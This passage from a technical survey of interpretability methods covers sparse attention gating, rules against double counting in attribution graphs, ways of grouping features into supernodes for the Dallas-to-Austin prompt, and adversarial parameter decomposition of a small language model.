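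*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* instead changes the model by giving each head a gate for every pair of positions. Each gate is either open or closed, and a closed gate blocks information between the two positions. The gate opens with probability σ(q·k), where q is the query, k is the key and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target.

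In GPT-2, this left 0.22% of the connections between positions open, and the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. In the sparse model, it took on average 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, to account for 90% of an edge. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace why they attended to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined the keys, and features for the punctuation around the word mainly determined the queries.

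Retraining GPT-2 to be sparse makes the edges much easier to explain, but the explanations describe the retrained model. This model predicts text almost as well as the original but may do so differently. The results would apply directly to a deployed model only if its developers adopted the sparse version.

### Which nodes can share a graph

Attribution graphs show that a circuit can contain nodes of different sizes, but not every combination makes sense. If a head is a node, a feature of its output cannot be a separate node, because the feature cannot change while the head's whole output stays fixed. A researcher can hold the feature fixed and change the rest of the output, but then the second node is the rest of the output, not the head.

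Including both a head and one of its parts also counts the same effect twice. In the earlier example, a head writes 2u + 3v, and the answer's score equals the amount of u. Removing the head lowers the score by 2, and so does removing only its 2u part. A graph with both nodes would appear to explain 4 points of a score that is only 2. The researcher can include the whole head or split it into 2u and 3v, but cannot include the head alongside either part.

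More generally, each part of what the network writes to the residual stream should belong to only one node. Several of the mixtures in use satisfy this condition:

- Whole attention heads can appear beside transcoder features, as they do in Dunefsky and colleagues' graphs, because the features replace only the MLP layers.
- A dictionary's features can appear beside its error term, because the error contains only what the features leave out.
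- One head can be a single node while another is split into features, provided that the features of the second head come only from its own output.
- Neurons can appear beside a direction inside a head. Yao and colleagues could replace head 13.7 with the single direction that carries grammatical number, but they could not keep the whole head as a node too.

An attribution graph cannot include both a whole MLP layer and the transcoder features that write to its output. With a cross-layer transcoder, these include features that read from earlier layers. The graph also cannot include both neurons and transcoder features for the same layer, because each set describes the layer's whole output.

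Adding a head to an attribution graph as a node also requires lowering some edge weights, because they already include the effect that passes through the head. Suppose an edge between two features has a weight of 6, and 4 of that passes through the head. If the researcher makes the head a node, the direct edge has to fall to 2, or the graph counts the 4 twice and shows a total effect of 10. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by recording each head's share as a label on the edge.

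The condition rules out double counting, but it does not show that a mixture of node types has the right level of detail. It also applies when researchers combine features into a supernode, since the supernode and one of its features cannot both be nodes.

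## Grouping the features of an attribution graph: the two-step capital question

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the prompt tests whether a graph can reveal a hidden middle step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this prompt and found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin".

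Even a pruned attribution graph has too many nodes to read as a list of steps. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) worked with a graph of 1,182 features for the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B. Researchers therefore sort related features into groups, called supernodes, and treat each group as one node. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt to do this by hand.

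### Hand-made supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues use the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group" to explain why supernodes are needed. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The features separate uses of the word more finely than this question requires, and grouping them fixes this without retraining the dictionary.

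In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the hand-made groups form a short chain:

1. "Dallas" and "state" features activate "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features, which respond to the word, activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features.

If this is right, changing the state should change which capital the model names, but the model should still name one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

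Researchers group features differently depending on the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes those with similar edges or similar effects on the logits. They generally want members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They also accept features with several meanings if one is relevant. For example, one member of their "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried clustering features automatically, by the directions the features write or by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

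### Edges between groups

The simplest way to calculate an edge between two groups is to add up the edges between their members:

weight from group S to group T = sum of the weights from every feature in S to every feature in T

If T is a single feature, this sum is exactly what S contributes to its activation before the threshold. The sum is less informative when the members differ. Suppose a "Texas" group contains features p and q, and a "say Austin" group contains r and s, with these made-up edge weights:

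| | To r | To s |
|---|---|---|
| From p | 3 | 1 |
| From q | 2 | −4 |

The edge between the groups has a weight of 3 + 1 + 2 − 4 = 2, which suggests that "Texas" mildly promotes "say Austin". However, removing p lowers the total input to "say Austin" by 4, while removing q raises it by 2. The grouped graph predicts the effect of removing both features but not of removing either one alone. The sum also treats a unit of activation in r as equal to a unit in s, although features can have very different scales.

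Grouping also hides the edges between members of a group and the order in which those members act. If the "Texas" group has one feature in layer 5 and another in layer 15, and the first affects the second through a "capital" feature in layer 10, the grouped graph has arrows in both directions between "Texas" and "capital". This looks like a loop, although information in the model only moves forward through the layers.

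### Tests for a sound group

Merging features into one node should not lose any difference in their effects, which suggests three tests for a group:

- **Inputs:** the members respond to the same inputs, so that they rise and fall together across the prompts being explained.
- **Effects:** the members have the same effects on later nodes, apart from a difference in overall strength.
- **Exchange:** a researcher can lower one member and raise another to compensate, and nothing later changes.

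The test of effects can be written as an equation. Let wᵢₜ be the effect of one unit of feature i on a later node t. Features i and j have matching effects if there is a single positive number k such that, for every t,

wᵢₜ = k × wⱼₜ

Their combined effect on t is then (k × aᵢ + aⱼ) × wⱼₜ, where aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations. Later nodes depend on the two activations only through the sum in brackets, so that sum can serve as the activation of a merged node. If k is 2, lowering aᵢ by 1 and raising aⱼ by 2 should leave later nodes unchanged.

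Similar inputs are weaker evidence than similar effects that two features belong in the same node. Features p and q might both be active whenever the prompt mentions Dallas, but they should not share a node because they affect "say Austin" differently. Conversely, a feature for Dallas and one for Houston could have the same effects on everything after them. Merging them would preserve the later part of the graph, but the new node would need a broader label than "Dallas".

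The exchange test is necessary because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Two features can have matching edges in the graph but affect attention patterns differently, and only an intervention in the original model that lets those patterns change would reveal the difference.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo's method groups features by their responses to a few prompts. A language model first picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records where each feature is most active on every probe and uses fixed rules to assign it to a group. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the "Texas" group. A later-layer feature that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before "Austin" joins the "say Austin" group.

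Several probes are more informative than one. On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature appears to detect the word "is". Across the probes, it also peaks on "the" and "as", and the next word is "capital" each time, so the method labels it "say capital".

For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 features in eight groups, while a public hand-made version for Gemma has 21 features in five groups. The larger set accounts for more of the graph, with a replacement score of 0.53 compared with 0.30. But adding features usually raises this score whether or not they belong together, so the higher score doesn't show that the groups are better.

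To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, letting attention change in response. They tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about each of the other 49 states by amplifying different sets of features from the Dallas graph. The features they suppressed always came from the automatic method.

| Features amplified | Average number per attempt | States redirected to "Austin" |
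|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 |
| Hand-made groups | 4 | 38 of 49 |
| 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 100 | 6 of 49 |
| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 3.4 | 0 of 49 |

The shuffled groups carried less than a third as much influence as the correctly labelled ones, so their failure alone isn't conclusive. But the 100 most influential features carried about twice as much influence as the automatic groups and still mostly failed, so the choice of features evidently matters more than their influence.

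The hand-made groups did almost as well with four features as the automatic groups did with nearly a hundred, so many members of the automatic groups may be unnecessary for the swap. The experiment shows that each set contains enough of the right features, but it doesn't show where the boundary of the "Texas" group should be.

Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The 72.8% figure is generous, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair, adjusted the strength after failures, and kept the best result. They also adjusted the strength for the random features, so the adjustment doesn't explain the gap. At the default strength, changing the state and capital features worked for 43.6% of pairs, and adding the city features reduced this to 31.5%. Even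 with the best settings, only 34.9% of swaps raised the new capital's logit, lowered the old one's and put the new capital ahead at the first predicted token.

Some failures suggest that a group's label was too specific or its members too varied. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote about Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. They suspect that the "Kansas" features represented cities in Kansas more generally. The method also worked less well on some other two-step questions. It succeeded on 77.8% of swaps between characters in books, but only 18.9% of those between paintings.

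### The same question with neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the hidden neurons of the MLP layers instead of dictionary features. They traced the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of their combined logits, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. From the remaining 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups: six for "capital", six for "state", two each for "Dallas" and "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

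They then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of a different state. A dictionary is therefore not necessary to find the middle step in this task.

The match with the features in Claude is not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier categories when they chose the 23 neurons. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". These neurons may well help to produce "Austin", but their labels describe their role in this question rather than what they do in general.

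A graph that shows only groups can also hide how much one member does. Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the four neurons in "say a capital" and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Clustering by causes and effects

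The same researchers later automated the grouping. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron by two profiles calculated from gradients. The input profile records how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. On a single prompt, the similarity of two neurons is

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

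where A is the cosine similarity of their input profiles and C that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons with an A of 0.9 and a C of 0.1 have a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If they push the answers in opposite directions, C is zero and so is the similarity. The method averages this over all the prompts where both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into a number of clusters that the researcher sets.

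Arora and colleagues wanted to group features with similar functions, keep opposing features apart, and avoid putting most features in one giant cluster. With 64 clusters on the capital questions, almost no pairs of features in the same cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering method. However, the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means members are much closer to their own cluster than to any other, and 0 means they are equally close to another cluster.

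Arora and colleagues also removed each cluster by setting its activations to zero. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and removing most clusters hardly changed that. Removing the one labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", probably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Removing a cluster that opposes southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

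The "Dallas Texas" cluster has a large effect, but its label suggests that it merges the city with the state, and the two-step explanation depends on separating them. Other clusters have similar labels, such as "Los Angeles California" and "Las Vegas Nevada". The choice of questions may cause this. If each state appears with only one city, a neuron for Dallas and a neuron for Texas both trace back to the word "Dallas" and promote "Austin", so their profiles look alike. Adding questions about Houston and San Antonio could separate them, because the Texas neuron should stay active when the city changes.

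### Grouping by description

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a short description of each feature from five passages that activate it strongly and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and merges or removes groups. It receives the original prompt and the three most likely answers, but not the layers or positions of the features or the edges between them. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

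The method produced a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 two-step questions put to Gemma-2-2B, half involving US states and half other countries. In two of the other three, the right feature was in the graph but GPT-5 mini didn't group it, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. Patel and colleagues found that setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it.

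This shows that the groups matter to the answer, but GPT-5 mini did not produce the 97 unprompted. It can easily infer that Texas is the middle step between Dallas and Austin, and its instructions include protecting intermediate reasoning steps. The instructions also require it to take group names from the feature descriptions, which makes it harder to invent a Texas group without any Texas features.

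Addition is a harder test because the intermediate steps are less obvious. Earlier work had found that models estimate the size of a sum and calculate its last digit along separate paths. Patel and colleagues' method mostly produced groups such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens", and only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. A group can be coherent even if it explains almost nothing about how the model adds. When another language model was given a group's description, it could pick the group's member out of ten features 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

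The method also works less well on neurons. On the capital questions it grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons, and for the question about Burlington it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues take the lower share as a sign that many neurons have no clear concept. But the neuron graphs had more than three times as many nodes, so they probably included more that hardly mattered. Poor descriptions may also have lowered the share, because in the tests of ADAG the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

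### How the methods compare

| Method | Same inputs | Same effects | Exchange | Intervention on whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Yes, on a few probes | No | Not tested | Swapped one state for another |
| ADAG | Yes, by gradients | On the final answers only | Not tested | Set each cluster to zero |
| Language-model annotation | Judged from descriptions | Partly, from promoted tokens | Not tested | Set the middle step to zero or doubled it |

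ADAG comes closest to grouping by function, but two neurons can have the same effect on the answer through different intermediate steps, and its output profiles would miss that difference. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) presents another automatic method, which compares the contexts in which features are most active. It calculates how much one feature's set of contexts would have to change to match another's, and finds groups similar to the hand-made ones for Dallas. This is a more detailed version of the test of inputs and doesn't directly measure effects.

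### Do the groups reflect the analyst's concepts?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the nodes of a feature graph as "learned by the interpreter" and treats such graphs as hypotheses about the computation. Grouping features into supernodes adds another layer of interpretation, because someone who expects the steps Dallas, Texas and Austin can look through hundreds of features, pick some that fit each step, and leave out the rest.

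The automatic methods do not remove this influence. Probe prompting starts from a list of concepts, and language-model annotation discards groups that seem irrelevant to the expected reasoning. Birardi and Paulo's rules assign features to four broad roles. When they ran several clustering methods on the features' response patterns without fixing the number of categories, the results ranged from 8 to 13 categories. They acknowledge that their own categories are deliberately coarser than the patterns in the data.

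One reply is that interventions can prove a grouping wrong. Swapping the features grouped under "Texas" changes the capital the model names much more often than swapping random or highly influential features does. We would have no reason to expect this if "Texas" were only a convenient label. The result is good evidence that the chosen features carry information about the state, but it doesn't show that they function as one unit in the model, especially since swapping four features works about as well as swapping a hundred.

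Another reply is that a method can form groups before anyone names them. ADAG uses only gradients to form its clusters, although people still choose the questions and the number of clusters. In one prompt, a user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking them all. Using ADAG, Arora and colleagues found a cluster that an analyst would be unlikely to propose, made up of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous". Doubling the cluster's activity raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 90%, and setting it to zero lowered the share to 12%.

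The exchange test would address the objection more directly. Researchers could lower one "Texas" feature in the original model, raise another to compensate, and check whether the activation of the "say Austin" features and the model's answer stay the same. They could then try the same exchange between a "Texas" feature and a "Dallas" feature. If exchanges work within the groups but fail between them, the grouping reflects a difference in the model's computation and not just in the analyst's labels.

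## Pieces of the weights as nodes: a small language model decomposed

Dictionary features, and the supernodes built from them, describe activations, the results of a network's computation. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights that produce those results. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms, because training encodes them there.

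*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole language model in this way. The model is small, with four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps its nodes within the model's own architecture, whereas a transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider layer of a different form.

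### Splitting a matrix into subcomponents

VPD rewrites each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each term uₖvₖᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent, which reads from one direction, vₖ, and writes to one direction, uₖ. If the input x has v₁·x = 3, the first subcomponent adds 3u₁ to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Unlike singular value decomposition, VPD can use more directions than the matrix has dimensions, and these can be at any angle to one another. This lets VPD separate mechanisms that the model stores in superposition.

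There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Bushnaq and colleagues narrow the choice with four requirements:

- The subcomponents must add up to the original weights. Including Δ guarantees this, and training keeps Δ small.
- As few subcomponents as possible should be necessary on any one input.
- The necessary ones must be enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others are present.
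- Each subcomponent should be simple. Having rank one is not enough, because a rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. Training therefore penalizes one subcomponent that is often necessary slightly more than two that are each necessary half as often.

To decide what is necessary, the researchers train a second network alongside the subcomponents. It reads the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

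m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may stay, disappear or shrink. Training pushes the importances down while penalizing any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's.

Two earlier methods led to this one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced pieces that could each span the whole network, and used gradients to choose the few that mattered most on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these pieces with rank-one subcomponents, learned how important each one was, and drew r at random. This second method worked on toy models where the first struggled.

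### Why unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose subcomponent A raises the logit of a word by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that tested only their joint removal could mark both as unimportant. But removing A alone lowers the logit by 3. Both subcomponents affect the logit on this input, and an explanation that omits them misses the cancellation.

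In a more extreme example, a decomposition could pass the weaker test yet reveal nothing about how the model works. For every text in the training data, a researcher could make up a separate set of weights that gives the right output on that text, and mark it as important only there. One last piece, marked as unimportant everywhere, would make the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the single piece marked as important for each text would reproduce the model's output perfectly, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table. The stricter requirement excludes this decomposition because leaving on the pieces that belong to other texts would ruin the output.

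The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and a second set explains the output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts.

Nobody can test every combination, and random values of r rarely come close to the worst one. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. With random values of r, the total shift is typically about 0.3. Keeping every upward shift and removing every downward one gives a shift of 5. VPD therefore also uses adversarial ablation, which searches by gradient ascent for the values of r that disturb the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training without this step produced decompositions that an adversarial search could make worse than random guessing.

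However, the test can be too strict. If the 100 small shifts in the same example are only interference from circuits that are idle on this text, most researchers would want to leave those circuits out of the explanation. So when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same r for each subcomponent across a whole batch of texts. Random interference differs from text to text, so the search has to find flaws that recur.

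### What the decomposition keeps

The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these have an importance above zero at each token. The table gives the model's prediction loss (lower is better) when different parts of the decomposition replace the weights.

| What remains | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
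| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Important subcomponents, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The loss with the 205 subcomponents is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less than single-layer or cross-layer transcoders with similar numbers of active units, for three ways of counting the units. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best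 single-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 when each layer received its normal input, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

However, those transcoders, which were trained on normal inputs, raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received an input already altered by the earlier replacements. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 with either kind of input. This comparison favours subcomponents more for their stability than for their sparsity.

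VPD also seems to avoid splitting one unit into many narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once in a million tokens. (The figure of 10,000 uses a different threshold.) By contrast, the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

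Although the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves vary between runs. In runs that differed only in their random starting point, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Transcoders with their usual training averaged 0.81 for single-layer and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. A second piece of evidence against splitting is that only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of features in the equivalent test of single-layer transcoders. The low similarity between runs weakens this evidence, because a match required a similarity above 0.5 and many subcomponents may have had no match at all.

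### Attention spread over several heads

A model's query matrix holds the query weights of all the heads in a layer. A subcomponent of that matrix reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to the queries of all six heads. Key subcomponents work the same way, so the attention score in head h is a sum over pairs:

score in head h = sum of (x·v) × (uʰ·kʰ) × (y·w)

As before, x is the residual vector at the current position, and y is the residual vector at a position it might attend to. The query subcomponent reads direction v and writes uʰ in head h, and the key subcomponent reads w and writes kʰ. If x·v is 2, y·w is 3 and uʰ·kʰ is 1.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair of subcomponents adds 9 to the attention score in the first head and 1.2 in the second. The model also rotates queries and keys according to the distance between the two positions, so a pair can interact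 more strongly at short distances than at long ones.

Every query and key subcomponent in layer 1 spans more than one head. This is weak evidence that the heads share work, since nothing in the method confines a subcomponent to one head. Attention to the previous token provides a better test. Head 1.1 shows this behaviour most clearly, and a researcher using heads as nodes would call it the previous token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which are important at nearly every token. When they removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on attention to recent tokens.

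Most of the heads involved read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as random subspaces would. This weakly suggests that the heads move different information from the same place, rather than being copies of one another.

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "and". Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at a short distance in some heads and a long distance in others. Head 1.1 takes part in this too. A graph with pairs of subcomponents as its units shows each role once, while a graph of heads would have to give head 1.1 both roles and repeat each role at several other heads.

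### "It is" and "there is"

Query subcomponent 308 responds to forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs, such as "seems" and "remain". It is active on "is" in both "she is" and "there is", but usually has causal importance only in "there is", because a query has no effect on attention without a suitable key. Bushnaq and colleagues found two key subcomponents that interact strongly with subcomponent 308, mainly in head 1.3 and to a lesser extent in head 1.5.

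| Key subcomponent | Responds to | What the pair detects |
|---|---|---|
| 218 | "it" | "It" followed by a linking verb |
| 485 | Mainly "there", but also "here" and "it" | "There is", "here are" and some cases of "it is" |

The first pair doesn't distinguish an "it" that refers to nothing, as in "it is unusual", from the "it" in "it is mine". It also makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. So "detects 'it' with a linking verb" describes the pair better than any grammatical category does.

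The two keys overlap, but their differences are a reason to keep them as separate nodes. When either is important, the same four value subcomponents are the most likely to be important too, so the two keys tend to move similar information. They differ in that key 218 hardly responds to "there", key 485 does not respond to the "it" in "make it probable", and a fifth value subcomponent is associated only with key 485. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace whether these differences matter in later layers.

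This example also shows why a subcomponent's activation is a poor guide to its role. The importance of query 308 depends on the words that came before, but a researcher who looked only at where it is active would describe it as a detector of linking verbs.

### Two graphs for one pronoun

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are important somewhere in the sentence, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the ones that matter to this prediction. They left the subcomponents unchanged and learned new importances that kept the probability of "her" high while using as few subcomponents as possible.

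They did this in two ways. Plain masking uses the importances directly as masks, which removes unimportant subcomponents, and it left 6 subcomponents. The stricter method uses random and adversarial masks, so "her" has to remain likely whatever mixture of unimportant subcomponents remains, and it left 150.

| Graph | Probability of "her", plain masking | Random masking | Adversarial masking |
|---|---|---|---|
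| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six form two short pathways:

1. Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". A value subcomponent and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer then carry the information that the word is female to "lost", where they promote "her".
2. Two subcomponents in MLP layer 2 respond to "lost" as a verb and promote pronouns.

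When the researchers removed the first pathway's attention output subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his", which supports part of this explanation. The six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the adversarial result shows that they are far from everything that affects the prediction. Other subcomponents make different words more likely, and when the search leaves those on and removes the ones that counteract them, the six cannot keep "her" likely.

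The strongest pathways in the larger graph are almost exactly the same two. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to interpret the whole graph, but they built a second one for "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Of its 160 subcomponents, 95 appear at the same positions in the graph for the princess. Those 95 include the pathway from the verb but not the one that carries femaleness.

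Plain masking again left six subcomponents for the sentence about the prince. With only these six, the model predicts "his" for the sentence about the princess too. The subcomponents that carry information from "prince" also respond in some female contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that a male pronoun may be the default, which the model overrides when it detects a female noun. Comparing the two graphs is therefore informative, even though neither is complete.

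### A bracket to close

The second example is the text "< u , v", where the model should close the bracket with ">". The model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Plain masking leaves 14 subcomponents, and the stricter method leaves 158.

In the small graph, the main route runs from "<" through the attention of layer 2 to the MLP subcomponents that promote ">". Two of those subcomponents, in MLP layers 2 and 3, have the largest direct effects on the answer in both graphs. Removing both from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046 and raises the probabilities of other closing symbols, so the model still predicts a closing symbol but no longer distinguishes which one is correct.

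The larger graph includes an earlier step, in which attention in layer 1 moves information about "<" to "v". This happens partly through query 316 and its two keys, one for recent tokens and one for boundaries. At "v", the information helps activate a layer 2 query for opening brackets. The two layers therefore work partly in series. Layer 1 supplies a hint that a bracket is open, which layer 2 uses to find the bracket and determine its kind.

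Bushnaq and colleagues checked this step by removing the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v".

| Where they removed the layer 1 outputs | Probability of ">" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| Larger graph, plain masking | About 1.000 | About 1.000 |

Under plain masking, the step appears unnecessary, although the original model depends on it heavily. With adversarial masking, removing the same subcomponents from the graph reduced the probability to 0.021, consistent with the original model.

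### Does the larger graph explain more?

For the bracket, the graph contains a step that matters in the unmodified model and that plain masking can miss. The graph also led to a new prediction. None of its queries seemed to depend on the comma, so the researchers tested whether the model would also close the bracket straight after "u". The model's top choice was still ">", at a lower probability of 0.119.

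For the pronoun, the larger graph mainly shows that the small one is incomplete. It adds 144 subcomponents, most of them unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all of them probably play some role, since the optimization would otherwise have removed them. But a subcomponent may survive the optimization only because it protects "her" against combinations of masks that the model would never produce by itself. That is a real role, but it explains less about how the model handles the sentence than helping to produce "her" when the model runs normally.

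One way to separate these roles would be to remove the extra subcomponents from the original model, one at a time and in small groups, on many similar sentences. Subcomponents whose removal changes the choice of pronoun belong in the explanation, while those that matter only under specially chosen masks could go on a separate list. Testing groups is necessary because removing one subcomponent may have little effect if others compensate, as the backup heads do in indirect object identification.

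Bushnaq and colleagues observe that graphs from plain masking often do better at the task than the model itself, and treat this as further evidence against those graphs. By that standard, the larger graph of 150 fails as the small one does, because under plain masking it gives "her" a probability of 1.000 instead of 0.586. This happens because their goal rewards a high probability for "her", not a match with the model's probabilities. Neither graph can therefore explain why the model leaves a 41% chance for other words. Researchers can instead use the method to match all the probabilities at one position, which would be a better goal for that question.

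Some of the 158 nodes for the bracket could probably be merged. Eight of the fourteen output subcomponents in layer 2 respond in or around angle brackets, markup and similar syntax. VPD includes a method for grouping subcomponents that tend to be important at the same tokens. This method put one value subcomponent from layer 1 and two from layer 2 into a group for left angle brackets. The researchers rarely used these groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents separately. For a graph of 158 nodes, though, grouping seems worthwhile if the members of a group pass the same tests as the members of a supernode.

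Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the problem with plain masking affects much of the earlier work on finding circuits. If so, it applies to the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained over singular directions. An earlier search by Wang and colleagues for the most damaging sets of heads resembled the adversarial test, but it removed heads inside the circuit, whereas VPD's search varies what is outside it.

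### How much robustness is enough?

The whole decomposition withstands only a weak attack. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's as the search for damaging masks takes more steps.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 160 steps, the search has found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal completely changes the output. Some of this damage may come from the search exploiting harmless interference, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible. They have no firm rule for how robust it should be, but they suggest asking which removals researchers would realistically make, and on which texts, and requiring robustness to those.

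This rule is sensible for editing a model, where the removals are known in advance, but less helpful for explaining one. The sizes of the pronoun and bracket graphs depend on how thorough the search is and how heavily the method penalizes extra nodes, so 150 is not a natural count of the parts that produce "her".

### Influence is not computation

The edges of these graphs come from gradients. The weight of an edge from subcomponent s to a later subcomponent t is

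weight = (slope of t's activation with respect to s's) × (activation of s) × (importance of s)

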